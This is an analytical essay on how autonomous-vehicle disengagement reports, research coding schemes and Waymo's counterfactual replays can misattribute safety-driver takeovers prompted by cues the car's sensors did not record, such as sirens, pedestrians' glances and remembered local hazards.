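In all three analyses, safety drivers started most disengagements, even though each analysis used different criteria for including reports. The ranking of causes is much less stable. In the data that Khan and colleagues used, planning fell from 30% of reports in 2022 to 9% in 2023, while prediction rose from 19% to 30%. They attribute such shifts to companies joining and leaving, and to changes in the software, where the cars drove, and how companies described the causes. Apple alone filed about 73% of the reports in 2022 and 49% in 2023, so a change in one company's wording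 could alter the national figures.

Companies had reported 159,840 disengagements over 3.67 million miles, but Boggs, Arvin and Khattak kept only 5,731 of them, less than 4%, according to Khan and colleagues' summary of the study. The researchers removed about 147,000 because they came from two companies that described every takeover by a driver as "operator takeover". This was sensible, since those reports gave no information about causes. Boggs and colleagues also removed planned tests, events in parking facilities and reports with no determinable cause. But a hidden cue tends to produce a takeover whose cause the company cannot determine, so the study's percentages describe takeovers that somebody had managed to explain.

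Zhang and colleagues trained a language model to find causes and effects in disengagement descriptions. Three student workers first labelled each word of a description as part of a cause, part of an effect or neither, and assigned each cause to one of nine categories. In "driver disengagement due to planning discrepancy", for example, the cause is "planning discrepancy" and its category is planning. After training on these labels, the model scored 0.90 at finding causes and effects in new descriptions. The score runs from 0 to 1 and combines how often the model's labels were right with how many of the correct labels it found. When a model also assigned the categories, the best score was 0.75.

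These scores measure agreement with the students, who had only the company's words to work from. If an engineer mistakenly reported a takeover prompted by a siren as a planning fault, the students and the model would both code it as planning, and the match would count as a success.

Khan and colleagues also tested language models. They coded the descriptions by hand, trained the models on those from 2022, and tested them on those from 2023. They conclude that the models could make coding faster and more consistent. But the 14,778 reports contained only 542 distinct descriptions, about one for every 27 reports, and even a better model can't recover details that the company left out.

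More recent work has not solved this problem. Kohanpour, Davoodi and Shaaban (2025), in *Trends in Autonomous Vehicle Performance*, analyse reports from 2019 to 2022 and call disengagements "crucial indicators". They define a disengagement as any transfer of control from the vehicle to a human driver, but the rule required companies to report only some of these transfers.

### Precaution and discomfort

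Khan and colleagues note that many safety drivers took over out of caution, because their employers had told them to if they had any doubt. Their scheme has six categories for faults in the automation and one for outside factors such as roadworks or another driver's illegal manoeuvre, but none for caution. Only about 1% of reports were classed as "unknown", so most of the cautious takeovers must be counted under some technical fault. That may often be correct, since a driver can be cautious because the car is doing something odd, but it is wrong when the driver was cautious because of a siren. Khan and colleagues warn that, because the reports' descriptions are so limited, their categories generally describe shortcomings in the system's performance, not root causes.

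Zhang and colleagues have a safety-driver category that includes discomfort and precaution. It contains 1,534 disengagements, about a fifth of those that drivers initiated. In their discussion, however, they attribute all driver-initiated disengagements to discomfort or insufficient trust, and recommend research on trust as a way to reduce unnecessary ones. This contradicts their table, which attributes 71% of driver-initiated disengagements to faults in the automation.

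A driver may trust the car completely to handle whatever it can detect, yet take over and brake for a siren because she knows the car can't detect sound. It is therefore a mistake to treat precautionary takeovers as a sign of low trust.

### Where a siren, a glance and a memory would be counted

How researchers code a cue outside the vehicle's sensors depends mostly on what the company writes. The table lists some possible wordings and the category each would probably fall under, judging by the category names.

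| Cue and possible wording | Boggs and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues | Khan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Siren: "emergency vehicle approaching" | Environment and other road users | Other driver and vehicle | Probably outside factors |
| Siren: "precautionary takeover" | No clear place | Safety driver | Unknown |
| Glance: "did not anticipate pedestrian crossing" | Environment and other road users, or planning | Planning | Prediction |
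| Remembered hazard: "too fast near school" | Control or planning | Control or planning | Control or planning |
| Remembered hazard: "driver uncomfortable" | No clear place | Safety driver | Unknown |

Takeovers prompted by a siren have the best chance of being labeled correctly. Boggs and colleagues list emergency vehicles among the causes, so at least some companies seem to have mentioned them before 2019. Khan and colleagues left this cause out because the descriptions from 2022 and 2023 did not clearly mention any emergency vehicles. This is weak evidence that such takeovers had stopped, since companies may have filtered them out or described them as something else. Even the older entry records only that an emergency vehicle was involved, so it covers both cars that detected an ambulance but handled it badly and cars that failed to detect it.

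The takeover prompted by the pedestrian's glance will probably be classified as a prediction fault, the largest category in Khan and colleagues' analysis. This label is partly correct, because the car did fail to predict that she would cross. But it could lead engineers to work on the prediction software when the real problem is that the perception software had already discarded the direction of her head. Khan and colleagues began with a category for communication with other road users, which would have suited a glance or a wave, but dropped it because none of the descriptions fit. Observers of ordinary traffic do see people exchange looks and occasional gestures, so the gap may reflect what companies write down more than what happens on the road.

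Takeovers prompted by a hazard the driver remembers are the hardest to recognise, because the reported reason can leave out what she knew about the street. "Too fast near school" describes a fault in the car's speed, though that speed may have been legal and reasonable for any driver who did not know when the school lets out. If the company writes "driver uncomfortable" instead, readers will probably attribute the takeover to the driver's temperament.

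None of these schemes has a category for a cue that the vehicle did not record. An analysis of more than 2,500 reports from 2021, which Khan and colleagues also summarise, classed 9% as having an unclear cause. Some of these may involve unrecorded cues, but "unclear" can equally mean that the company wrote too little. Reports would need separate entries for what the driver responded to and whether the vehicle recorded it, rather than one more category, because "emergency vehicle" and "not recorded" can both be true of the same takeover.

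### Why miles per disengagement misleads

The old reports gave each company's mileage and disengagements, so anyone could rank the companies by miles per disengagement. A higher number looked like better technology. Companies objected to this use of the figures, and FenderBender's *Self-Driving Car Startups Question Data Mandate* (2020) reports developers' complaints that the requirement was not a relevant or accurate measure of progress. The developers had an obvious interest in publishing less, but they were right on this point. The California DMV states that the reports "are not designed for comparative analysis across companies".

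Suppose two companies run identical cars for 10,000 miles each on the same streets, and each company's safety drivers take over 20 times. One company reports all 20 takeovers, which gives 500 miles per disengagement. The other replays each takeover in simulation, finds that the car would have been fine in 18 of them, and reports only two, which gives 5,000 miles per disengagement. If some of those 18 takeovers were for sirens or glances, the second company has improved its figure partly by leaving out dangers that its simulator could not represent.

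A company's instructions to its drivers affect its reported figure as much as the filter does. A company that tells its drivers to take over at the slightest doubt will get a worse figure than one that tells them to wait, though the cautious policy is safer for everyone on the street. Ranking companies by this figure therefore penalises caution and gives them some reason to discourage takeovers based on a hunch, many of which may rest on cues outside the vehicle's sensors.

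Disengagement figures also depend on where the cars drive. An empty freeway has fewer pedestrians and side streets than a city centre, and the mix of roads can change quickly. Khan and colleagues put the share of disengagements on streets at about 60% in 2022 and 24% in 2023. Consumer Watchdog adds that some companies rely more on simulation than others, and that engineers sometimes disengage deliberately to check their systems. A company could also do its hardest testing in another state, where its disengagements would not be counted.

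The average for all companies can also mislead. Companies reported 159,840 disengagements up to 2018, or 4.35 per 100 miles, but two companies filed more than nine-tenths of them, so the average mostly describes those two. Favarò, Eurich and Nader (2018) had already pointed out several shortcomings in the rules in *Autonomous vehicles' disengagements*, after analysing the mileage and causes in early reports.

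### What the reports are still good for

The old reports are reasonable evidence of who tested on California's public roads, how far they drove, and who or what initiated the disengagements they chose to report. They also show how companies publicly explained takeovers. A reader can compare a company's reports from year to year if its reporting practice, instructions to drivers and choice of roads stayed much the same. The reports rarely contain enough information to check this, so a sudden improvement is a reason to ask the company what it changed.

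Official disengagement reports can't show how often drivers took over because of cues the vehicle's sensors couldn't detect. They can't even establish a minimum, because a phrase such as "precautionary takeover" fits a takeover prompted by such a cue, by the driver's preference or by a real fault equally well. If the phrase is common in a company's reports, that is a good reason to ask for the logs and for whatever the drivers said at the time.

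Under the new rules, the California DMV can ask for more detail on a reported failure. It lists camera footage, the vehicle's speed, the commands the automation issued, and the distance to relevant objects, for up to 30 seconds before the event. These would help an investigator find a pedestrian's glance that the perception stack had discarded. The list does not mention sound or an account from the driver, so even a full response might not reveal a siren.

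## Assigning a cause to a single takeover afterwards

An engineer with the full log can check things that an official report leaves out, such as whether the software had detected a pedestrian before the safety driver braked. The engineer usually finds the moment of takeover, looks back through the scene, checks the output of each part of the software, names a root cause and grades the event's severity.

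Companies seldom publish reviews of this kind, but a team at the Technical University of Munich published one for its own test car. *Disengagement Analysis and Field Tests* (Seegert, Oefinger and colleagues, 2026) gives a cause and a severity grade for each of the car's 30 disengagements.

### From the switch-off to the root cause

The log shows when the automation switched off, but the driver may have begun to act slightly earlier, so Wang and Zhou also look for the first brake or steering action. They count steering only if the car detects the driver's input and the wheel is turning faster than 2 degrees per second, and then trace the action back to its start. They leave out the accelerator because pressing it switches the automation off in some cars and only overrides it in others. Even with these rules, it can be unclear whether an action is connected to the switch-off. In 54 of the 308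 disengagements they examined closely, the only recorded input came more than two seconds before the automation switched off.

The reviewer then watches the seconds before the takeover. Wang and Zhou's clips go back 10 seconds. *InterScenes* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a dataset of traffic encounters recorded in Shanghai, includes 8 seconds before each takeover and 12 seconds after. These clips are long enough to show another car cutting in, but the driver may have passed a school sign, or first heard a faint siren, before the clip begins.

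Checking the software means tracing the fault from one module to the next. The Munich car stored the main inputs and outputs of each module, so the reviewer could see where the fault began. In one case, the perception stack lost track of a bus ahead, and the planner accelerated the car toward it. Accelerating was reasonable given the planner's input, which showed an empty road, so the root cause was perception.

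Another case also involved a bus, but the reviewer blamed the planner. The automated car was turning left across oncoming traffic, and a bus hid an approaching car that had right of way. The perception stack detected that car too late for the automation to react, and the safety driver intervened. Perception had reported everything in the sensors' view. Seegert and colleagues held the planner at fault because it had no way of allowing for hidden vehicles. The software included a prototype module for hidden hazards, but it covered only pedestrians, and the team had switched it off. The verdict depends on what a planner is expected to do, and a reviewer who expected less might have blamed the position of the sensors or nobody at all.

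The possible root causes in the Munich scheme are localisation (working out where the car is), perception, planning, control, the underlying computer system, hardware and the human. The reviewer assigns "human" by elimination, when the driver seems over-cautious and the log contains no proof that anything in the car failed.

The severity grades have a similar gap. The table lists all five and applies them to the siren takeover.

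| Grade | When it applies | Does the siren takeover fit? |
|---|---|---|
| Critical safety failure | A collision, a road departure or another serious hazard was imminent | No, the log shows a clear junction |
| Precautionary | The car misbehaved for a short time but would probably have recovered | No, the car did nothing wrong |
| Regulatory violation | The car was about to break a traffic rule, without physical danger | No, the light was green |
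| Operational deadlock | The car stopped safely but could not find a way to continue | No, the car was moving |
| False positive | The car was driving safely and legally, and the driver acted from discomfort or caution | Yes |

A careful reviewer who follows this scheme will therefore record the siren takeover as a false positive caused by the human. The reviewer can't grade it "precautionary", though that seems a better description, because that grade requires evidence that the car was misbehaving.

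### Thirty disengagements in four days

The test car was a Volkswagen van with cameras and lidar, running a modified version of Autoware Universe, an open-source self-driving system. In September 2025 it made 26 rides on a fixed suburban route of up to 9.9 km. The route included town streets, a rural road, a stretch of motorway, 13 traffic lights, two roundabouts and one left turn with no signal to hold back oncoming traffic. Each ride had a safety driver, a second person who monitored the software, and a remote operator who could also take over or guide the car.

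The car covered 236 km in automated mode in 378 minutes. The 30 disengagements averaged one every 7.9 km, or every 12.6 minutes. Six rides had none, and no ride had more than three.

| Root cause | Disengagements | Share | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | 12 | 40% | Lost an object it had been tracking (8), misread a traffic light (4) |
| Planning | 8 | 26.7% | Got stuck behind vehicles standing in the lane (6), did not allow for hidden traffic (2) |
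| Human | 6 | 20% | The safety driver intervened although the car was driving safely and legally |
| Hardware | 3 | 10% | The software lost its connection to the vehicle's controls |
| Localisation | 1 | 3.3% | The estimated position drifted by about 2 metres |

The log is good evidence for most of these events. If the software reads a red light as green, the reviewer does not need to know what the driver heard. The two hardware failures that occurred while the car was steering are also clear, because the car lost control and nearly hit the edge of the road. They are hardly takeovers in the usual sense, since the automation had already stopped working when the driver stepped in.

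The percentages are much less certain than the individual verdicts. With only 30 events, the 95% confidence interval is about 25% to 58% for the perception share and about 14% to 44% for the planning share. These intervals overlap too much to show which of the two causes more disengagements in this car.

The verdicts also come from an expert annotator, and Seegert and colleagues do not report a second opinion. Wang and Zhou had reviewers in their team relabel 325 clips without seeing the original labels, and the two sets of labels agreed on 79.4% of the clips. Because some labels are much more common than others, labels assigned at random in the same proportions would have matched about 56% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this and is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was only moderate at 0.53.

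Wang and Zhou's reviewers had an easier task than the Munich annotator. They had to say whether the car was turning, changing lanes, stopping at a signal or staying in its lane, which is usually visible. If a second reviewer in Munich had disagreed as often, about six of the 30 verdicts would have been different.

### The six takeovers judged unnecessary

Seegert and colleagues conclude that in the six "human" cases the car was driving safely and legally and would probably have handled the situation itself. In five, the car was approaching an object it had detected, and in the sixth it was at the stop line of a traffic light. The researchers attribute these takeovers to the drivers' lack of trust in the car, and suggest that it should do more to show the driver how confident it is.

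This reading is plausible because a driver approaching an obstacle can't tell whether the car is about to brake or hasn't noticed it. The Munich car had lost track of objects eight times and misread red lights three times, so drivers had reason to worry near objects and traffic lights. Sirens and remembered hazards, by contrast, can make a driver brake when there is nothing in front of the car. If such cues had prompted most of the six takeovers, it would be a coincidence that five of them happened near detected objects.

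However, this may not be much of a coincidence. In a town, a car is approaching some detected object much of the time, so the pattern would mean more if the study also included how often the driver approached objects without taking over. A detected object could also be a pedestrian at the kerb, and if the driver braked because the pedestrian was looking the other way, the log would look the same. Seegert and colleagues do not say what the five objects were.

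Distrust can also be well founded. Something went wrong with the car about every 16 minutes, excluding the six disputed cases. A driver who has seen it accelerate towards a bus has good reason to brake early the next time there is a bus ahead, even if the car would have stopped. Calling that takeover a "false positive" reflects that it was unnecessary in hindsight, but not that it was reasonable at the time.

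Seegert and colleagues used only recorded data, which is the main weakness of their review. They think this reduced bias from the drivers' commentary, but acknowledge that it left out what drivers and remote operators could have added, such as "perceived intent or environmental cues". They recommend interviewing drivers afterwards, recording short notes at the time of each disengagement, or recording sound. Because they had none of these, they are too confident in their abstract when they present the interventions as unnecessary and as evidence of a lack of trust.

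Six of the 30 events (20%) were judged to be over-cautious takeovers. If two of those six were responses to a real cue that the log doesn't contain, the share falls to 13%. The 95% interval for the original 20% runs from about 10% to 37%, so 30 events are too few to distinguish a true share of 13% from one of 20%, or even 35%. The real uncertainty is wider, because the interval treats the events as independent although they all come from one car on one route in the same week.

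A reviewer could also make the opposite error and blame the car for a takeover triggered by a cue its sensors didn't pick up. If a driver took over because of something she heard just as the car was making a mistake, the reviewer would find the mistake, record it as the cause and have no reason to look further. Such cues could therefore have triggered some of the other 24 disengagements, although probably not the five in which a remote operator freed a stuck car.

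### Asking drivers at the time

In the Porsche study, Schwager and colleagues had drivers record their reasons on the road because they considered vehicle data alone too ambiguous. In each voice note, the driver described what she did, the situation, why she intervened and what she wanted the car to do instead. The researchers then turned the notes into labels by hand. In one case, the car slowed for a bend and the driver pressed the accelerator. The labels recorded the pedal, the bend, a personal preference and a wish for a higher speed.

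Twenty-six people took part, but problems with the notes and the data loggers left only 17 in the final dataset. They drove 4,334 km on 165 commuting trips. More than half of their interventions reflected personal preference, and about a quarter were responses to traffic.

Only 2.3% of the interventions had an unknown reason, partly because the researchers still assigned a reason when a note was missing or incomplete if the vehicle data made it obvious. Some of the labels therefore come from the kind of inference they had set out to avoid, though only in cases they considered clear.

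The category labels still don't show whether the car's sensors could have picked up what the driver noticed. Braking for a siren, or because a pedestrian is looking the wrong way, would come under "traffic interactions", along with braking for a red light. Giving way and stopping at red lights make up about 72% of that category, and restarting the system after a long stop makes up another 11%. The remaining 17% includes overtaking, merging, cars cutting in and other events.

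Takeovers based on local knowledge are more likely to be recorded as "personal preference". A commuter who slows down because children often cross at a certain corner may say only that she wanted to go slower there. The study's figures suggest a limit on how often this happened, because most of the preferences were for going faster. On straight roads, about 85% of the preference interventions raised the speed. Summed over all road types, preferences for going slower made up only about a sixth of the preference cases, or roughly 9% of all interventions. Any remembered hazards that drivers described as preferences are probably within that 9%.

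*Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, a later paper from the same group, reports that individual drivers intervened consistently in a few particular bends but not in similar ones, which is a further hint that the location matters. If a driver simply preferred to take bends faster or slower, we would expect her to intervene in the similar ones too. She may know something about those particular bends, such as a hidden driveway, or the car may have driven them at an odd speed because of a quirk in its map.

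The Porsche percentages can't show how many of the six Munich cases were a matter of taste. Porsche drivers had to intervene in many situations that the Munich car was supposed to handle, such as giving way to crossing traffic, because their system was only a level 1 speed control. The researchers also preferred rural commutes, because city traffic would have interrupted the system too often. Only about a quarter of the distance was in towns, where most glances, waves and sirens occur.

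The voice notes are more useful as a model for reviewing takeovers in test cars. If each of the six Munich cases had come with a note, the annotator could have distinguished a driver who thought the car hadn't seen the van from one who thought the man on the kerb was about to step out. Both kinds of takeover otherwise count as over-caution.

### Sorting takeovers by how the car moved

Much of the earlier work that Schwager and colleagues found too ambiguous uses recordings by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) of people driving cars with level 2 assistance on ordinary trips. The drivers did not note why they took over, so researchers had to infer the reasons from the recordings.

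Yang, McKerral and colleagues (2023), in *Takeover Context Matters*, sorted 739 takeovers by 16 men into groups. Eight of the men drove Cadillacs with Super Cruise and eight drove Teslas with Autopilot. The researchers described each takeover by how the car moved in the next ten seconds, including changes of speed, braking and steering. A program then started with every takeover as its own group and repeatedly merged the two most similar groups. The researchers decided where to stop by looking at a tree diagram of the mergers.

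About 63% of the takeovers fell into groups labelled "normal", in which the car travelled at motorway speed and its movement hardly changed. Another 23% were "braking" takeovers. The rest fell into smaller groups in which the driver accelerated, made an evasive manoeuvre or, in Teslas only, swerved to the right.

These groups describe the driver's response but little of what prompted it. A driver who brakes for a siren falls into the same group as one who brakes for a motorway exit. Yang and colleagues therefore looked for likely reasons in the surroundings, from ten seconds before each takeover to a minute after it. When Super Cruise drivers left the motorway within that minute, they did so on average 14.5 seconds after a braking takeover and 30.1 seconds after a normal one.

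This is a good reason to look well past the moment of takeover. Wang and Zhou's clips end ten seconds after the automation switches off, so a driver who brakes 14.5 seconds before an exit could seem to have braked for no reason. Searching a full minute still explains only some cases, since an exit followed within that time in 42% of the braking takeovers with Super Cruise. For the others, Yang and colleagues point to slow traffic ahead and to rarer sights such as a roadside police car with flashing lights.

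The paper goes further with the smaller groups, attributing most of these takeovers to unwanted actions of the automation, such as braking or steering too hard in slow traffic. The recordings show the cars doing this beforehand, and it would annoy many drivers, but nobody asked these drivers whether that was why they took over.

Another MIT study, by Gershon and colleagues (2021), which Schwager and colleagues summarise, classified 428 disengagements by hand as strategic, manoeuvre or control. These categories correspond roughly to decisions about the route, about actions such as changing lanes, and about moment-to-moment speed and steering. They are more informative than the car's movement, but they still classify decisions, so pulling over for an ambulance and pulling over for a slow lorry both count as manoeuvres. Such groupings can help a company choose which of its thousands of logs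 to examine, but they do not identify the cause of any one takeover.

### How a reviewer can get it wrong

Reviewers can call a justified takeover needless, especially when the driver acted early. Tian and colleagues compared takeovers with ordinary encounters using the time to collision, which is how long two road users would take to hit each other if neither changed speed or direction. At the closest point, the median was about 1 second in takeovers and 3 seconds in ordinary encounters, so takeovers usually occurred in tighter situations. But in one case they show, the safety driver intervened while there was still plenty of room. Although the car had cameras facing in four directions, lidar and a camera in the cabin, the researchers needed an interview to learn that the driver had been reacting to how she expected the encounter to develop.

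Tian and colleagues call such takeovers "anticipatory" but do not say how many of the roughly 70 takeovers in their data were of this kind. The Munich left turn shows why they are hard to grade. The driver intervened once the hidden car had appeared, and the reviewer found a fault in the planner. If she had guessed that something might be behind the bus and braked two seconds earlier, the log might have shown only a bus and a clear gap. If the other car had then stopped or turned off, the reviewer would probably have graded the takeover a false positive. The scheme can therefore give a worse grade to the more skilful driver. Replaying the scene in simulation does not solve this, because the information missing from the log is also missing from the simulator. It is safer to record such a takeover as "no cause found in the log" than as "no cause".

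A reviewer may also attribute the takeover to a visible road user who had nothing to do with it. Suppose a cyclist was waiting at the junction when the driver braked for the siren. A reviewer looking for an explanation would find the cyclist, conclude that the driver had expected him to pull out, and perhaps record a prediction fault. This mistake is harder to catch than the first because the case looks explained, so nobody has a reason to reopen it.

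In 68% of the encounters that Tian and colleagues collected, at least six other road users were within 20 metres of the car. Their software ranks the nearby road users, mainly by how urgent the conflict with each one is, and marks the top one as the main participant. A language model then describes the encounter and can revise some of the initial labels. Two people checked a set of these descriptions against the same images and movements that the software had used, and accepted 85.2% of them. This high acceptance rate does not rule out a cause that was missing from those data. Methods such as DRARL, which automatically look for the reason behind a disengagement, are likewise limited to what the log recorded.

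Timing can help show whether a bystander prompted the takeover. If a cyclist had been standing still for ten seconds when the driver suddenly braked, his presence does little to explain the braking. He is a much more likely cause if he put his foot on the pedal half a second before the driver braked. The reviewer can also look for other logs in which drivers passed a waiting cyclist without touching the brake.

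The driver's own account can also be wrong, because people can unintentionally invent a reason afterwards. There is little direct evidence that this happens in takeovers. Yang and colleagues note that some of the Tesla users did not know why a disengagement had happened, but that is different from making up a reason. A safety driver who has to fill in a form is likely to write something, and if she watches the video first, she may well choose whatever she can see in it. She would then blame the bystander herself, and the reviewer would have two sources that seem to agree, even though her account came from the video.

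The Porsche drivers had less opportunity for this because they recorded their reasons soon after each intervention. They also admitted that some interventions were accidental. A note made at the time is better evidence than an answer given a week later, though it is not proof.

A reviewer can often test the driver's account of a takeover. Dismissing the account without testing it risks calling a justified takeover needless, and accepting it untested may put an invented reason on record. If the driver says she heard a siren, the ambulance service may have a record of a vehicle nearby at that time, and the video may show other cars pulling over. If she says she knew the school was about to let out, the reviewer can compare the time of the takeover with the school's timetable. A claim that a pedestrian "wasn't looking" is worth checking against the original video as well as the perception stack's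 output.

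## Testing by replay whether a takeover was needed

When a reviewer can't find the cause of a takeover in the log, she can still ask whether anything bad would have happened without it. Companies try to answer this with a replay, a simulation of what the automation would have done if the driver hadn't taken over. Researchers often call this counterfactual simulation.

### How a replay works

*Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020) gives the most detailed public description of how this replay works, using takeovers from 2019 in cars run by Waymo, the driverless taxi company. The simulation starts with the car's position, speed and acceleration just before the takeover. The version of the software that was driving that day then receives the recorded sensor data and controls a simulated car for a few seconds.

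At first, everyone else on the road moves exactly as in the recording. If the simulated car never overlaps another road user, the result is "no contact". An overlap doesn't yet count as a collision, because the other person might have reacted. Schwall and colleagues give the example of a Waymo car that slows for a pedestrian near a crossing, with another car behind it. The safety driver sees that the pedestrian isn't going to cross, so she takes over and resumes speed. In the replay, the Waymo car keeps slowing and the car behind runs into it, because that car still moves as recorded, when its driver had no reason to brake.

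In cases like this, Waymo replaces the recorded movement with a behaviour model, a program that predicts how a person would respond. The driver behind brakes or swerves after a realistic reaction time. Waymo based these models on data from real collisions and near-collisions, and each one gives a single response to a given situation. If the vehicles still collide, the engineers estimate how serious the impact would have been.

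Engineers can also run new software over entire old logs. According to *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (Webb, Smith and colleagues, 2020), this is much easier on a large scale, but replaying only the time after a takeover is more credible because the software under test was driving until then.

Either way, the engineers assume that the recording contains everything that could have endangered the car, that any danger would have arrived within the simulated period, and that other people would have moved as they do in the recording or the model.

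### What Waymo has used it for

Fortune (2016) reported that Google's test drivers had taken control for safety reasons 69 times in one reporting period. Google replayed all 69 and concluded that the car would have touched something in 13 of them.

In 2019, Waymo's cars drove more than 6.1 million miles around Phoenix with a safety driver on board. Schwall and colleagues replayed the disengagements in simulation and found contact in 29 of them, less than 0.1% of the total. Five of these contacts would probably have set off an airbag, and none would be expected to cause severe injuries.

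If 29 contacts are less than 0.1% of the total, there must have been more than 29,000 disengagements, or at least one every 210 miles. The paper counts every time automated mode ended, and only a tiny fraction of these had to do with safety, so the 0.1% figure doesn't mean the drivers were wrong 99.9% of the time. Google's 69 cases were all safety-related, which is probably the main reason 19% of them led to simulated contact.

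Waymo still uses simulated outcomes when deciding whether to release new software. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) lists twelve criteria for that decision. One is the predicted number of collisions per million miles. Waymo counts both real collisions and those that occurred only in replays, then compares the rate with a benchmark for human drivers. Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* (2025) confirms that the company already applies the criteria and adds that no single metric is enough.

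A takeover that passes the replay adds no collision to this prediction. If many such takeovers were responses to dangers missing from the log, the predicted rate would be too low. Waymo also compares its predictions with what happens after release. That comparison could show that the total was wrong, but not which takeovers the engineers had misjudged.

The simulations have changed since 2019. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) calls replaying recorded data "insufficient" because the surrounding traffic does not react to what the car does. The company now relies on closed-loop simulation, in which the other road users respond to the simulated car. It also uses a program called the Critic to look for poor driving on the road and in simulation.

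Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a process in which the Critic starts with trips that had no safety driver. If a car on such a trip fails to detect a siren, there is no takeover to mark the moment for review.

### Why a missing siren produces a "safe" result

If a safety driver hears a fire engine that the car's sensors don't detect and brakes for it, the fire engine is missing from both the log and the replay. The simulated car crosses the intersection safely, so the engineer marks the takeover as unnecessary. Repeating the replay would give the same result, because every run leaves out the fire engine.

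A more realistic simulator doesn't necessarily help. Axios' *Robotaxis are learning to drive in an AI-simulated world* (2026) reports that the company Waabi gives its simulator a "realism score" of 99.7%, based on how closely a car's driving in simulation matches its driving on the road. But a car that can't hear will cross the junction the same way on a real street with a fire engine sounding its siren nearby as in a simulation without one. This kind of score could therefore be almost perfect even though the simulation left out the danger.

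Waymo's cars have microphones. Webb and colleagues list audio units among the sensors, as does an Embedded Vision Summit notice for a 2026 talk by Waymo's Chen Wu. If the log includes the siren and the replay passes the sound to the software, the replay can test whether the car would have responded. Waymo's 2025 account of its simulator shows artificial camera and lidar data but doesn't mention sound. Anyone assessing a replay of a siren takeover should therefore check whether the software received the siren audio.

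### When the takeover changes what happens next

The driver's action can keep the hazard out of the recording. Suppose a woman at the kerb is looking away from the car, and the safety driver brakes and sounds the horn. She looks round and stays on the pavement throughout the log, so she also stays there in the replay while the simulated car drives past. But she may have stayed there only because of the horn, which the simulated car never sounded.

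Waymo's 2019 method could not detect a collision that the replay had missed, because it used a behaviour model only when the simulated car overlapped with a recorded road user. The model could therefore only rule out false collisions.

Recorded road users also become less realistic as the simulated car departs from the real car's path. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025) warn in *DRARL* that tuning software to one fixed recording may make it more dangerous. *Efficient Safety Testing of Autonomous Vehicles via Adaptive Search over Crash-Derived Scenarios* (2025) still has the other vehicle follow a predetermined path whatever the automated car does.

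Recorded sensor data also become inaccurate when the simulated car's position differs from the real car's. If the driver brakes moderately from 40 km/h while the simulated car carries on, the simulated car is about 13 metres ahead after three seconds. Unless the simulator corrects for this, the software receives camera images taken that far behind the simulated car. Generating new images avoids the mismatch, but the simulator still needs a source for the contents of the scene.

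Behaviour models let the other road users react, but they can also remove the reason for the takeover. Zhou and colleagues point out that road users who leave their recorded paths will probably not repeat whatever made the driver intervene. In some runs of the simulator they built for training, a road user therefore repeats the recorded movement up to the takeover and reacts only afterwards. This works for a cyclist who has already sped across the road, but not for a woman who was about to step off the kerb, because the recording contains no step to repeat.

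A model that receives only her position and speed also can't distinguish her from someone watching the car. Most people standing at a kerb wait for a car to pass, so the simulated woman will probably wait too.

A reviewer can sometimes supply information the model lacks. In one of the 2019 cases, late at night, another car was driving towards the Waymo car on the wrong side of the road. Schwall and colleagues judged that its driver was probably impaired or very tired, so they simulated the driver making no attempt to avoid the collision. In the simulation, the Waymo car stopped and the other car hit it at 29 mph. A reviewer who notices in the video that the woman is looking away could likewise simulate her stepping out.

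She could also run the scene many times with different responses. If the woman steps into the car's path in one run out of ten, the result is a 10% risk of collision, whereas a model with a single response might have given "no contact". Schwall and colleagues suggest such probabilities as a possible improvement. However, the 10% has to be based on how often people who look away step out, and a log that records the woman only as a standing figure can't provide that.

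### What a "safe" result establishes

A "safe" result shows that the tested version of the software would probably not have hit anything in the simulation during the seconds it covered. This is useful when the suspected hazard is in the log. If a driver braked because she thought the car hadn't noticed a parked van, and the replay shows the car stopping for the van in good time, that is good evidence that the software could handle it. The result doesn't rule out that something else was approaching, or show that the driver was wrong to act.

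Waymo made this distinction in an early case. In August 2016, one of its cars in Mountain View, California, began braking for a pedestrian entering a crossing. The safety driver took over and also braked. The car stopped safely, but another driver changing lanes hit it from behind. Waymo's *Scenes from the street, December 2016* (2016) reports that in the replay the software also stopped the car before the crossing, braking slightly less hard and stopping a little closer to it. Waymo still called its driver "100% correct" to brake, and said there was no way to know whether the software's gentler stop would have prevented the collision.

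A simulated collision also needs checking. *WM-Cov* (2026), a paper on testing with simulators that generate reactive traffic, warns that these simulators can produce unrealistic movements and roads that don't match the map. It treats them as "test infrastructure rather than as a test oracle", so a result counts as evidence only after an audit of the scene. A simulated collision gives the engineer a specific event to examine, but few people will look again at a takeover if its replay shows no collision.

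### Looking forward as well as back

The seconds after a takeover may show what the driver had heard or expected. Two of the simulated collisions from 2019 involved cars pulling out of driveways where they had been hidden from the Waymo car's view. Waymo could simulate these collisions because the cars came into view in time to be part of the scene. If they had stayed hidden, the replays would probably have shown an empty road.

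Reviewers can only do this if the log continues past the takeover. Zhou and colleagues define a case as the seconds before the takeover, and their program searches those seconds for unusual movements by other road users. If it finds none, it classes the takeover as "casual" and discards it. It would also discard the takeover for the fire engine, even if the engine crossed in front of the car moments later.

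Suppose the driver brakes 90 metres before the junction, at 40 km/h, and stops after about 20 metres. Eight seconds after the takeover, the fire engine comes into the camera's view from the side street, and a second later it crosses the car's lane. A five-second replay ends with the simulated car still about 35 metres short of the junction, so the result is "safe". In a ten-second replay, the simulated car is just reaching the junction at eight seconds, and at nine it is 10 metres into it, in the engine's path. Even if it brakes hard as soon as the engine appears, it needs about 8 metres to stop, plus the distance it covers before the brakes take effect.

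The reviewer should still check that the engine was the cue. If it averaged 40 km/h, it was about 90 metres up the side street when the driver braked, so she could plausibly have heard it. Emergency vehicles are also rare enough that one is unlikely to appear within eight seconds of a takeover by chance. A pedestrian stepping off the kerb eight seconds later would be much weaker evidence, because pedestrians often do that on a busy street. The reviewer can estimate the chance of a coincidence by counting how often the same kind of event occurs within eight seconds after moments when nobody took over.

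The predicted collision is less certain than the explanation for the takeover. The fire engine's crew may have crossed without slowing because they could see that the car had stopped. They might have braked for a moving car, so the reviewer also needs a behaviour model for the engine.

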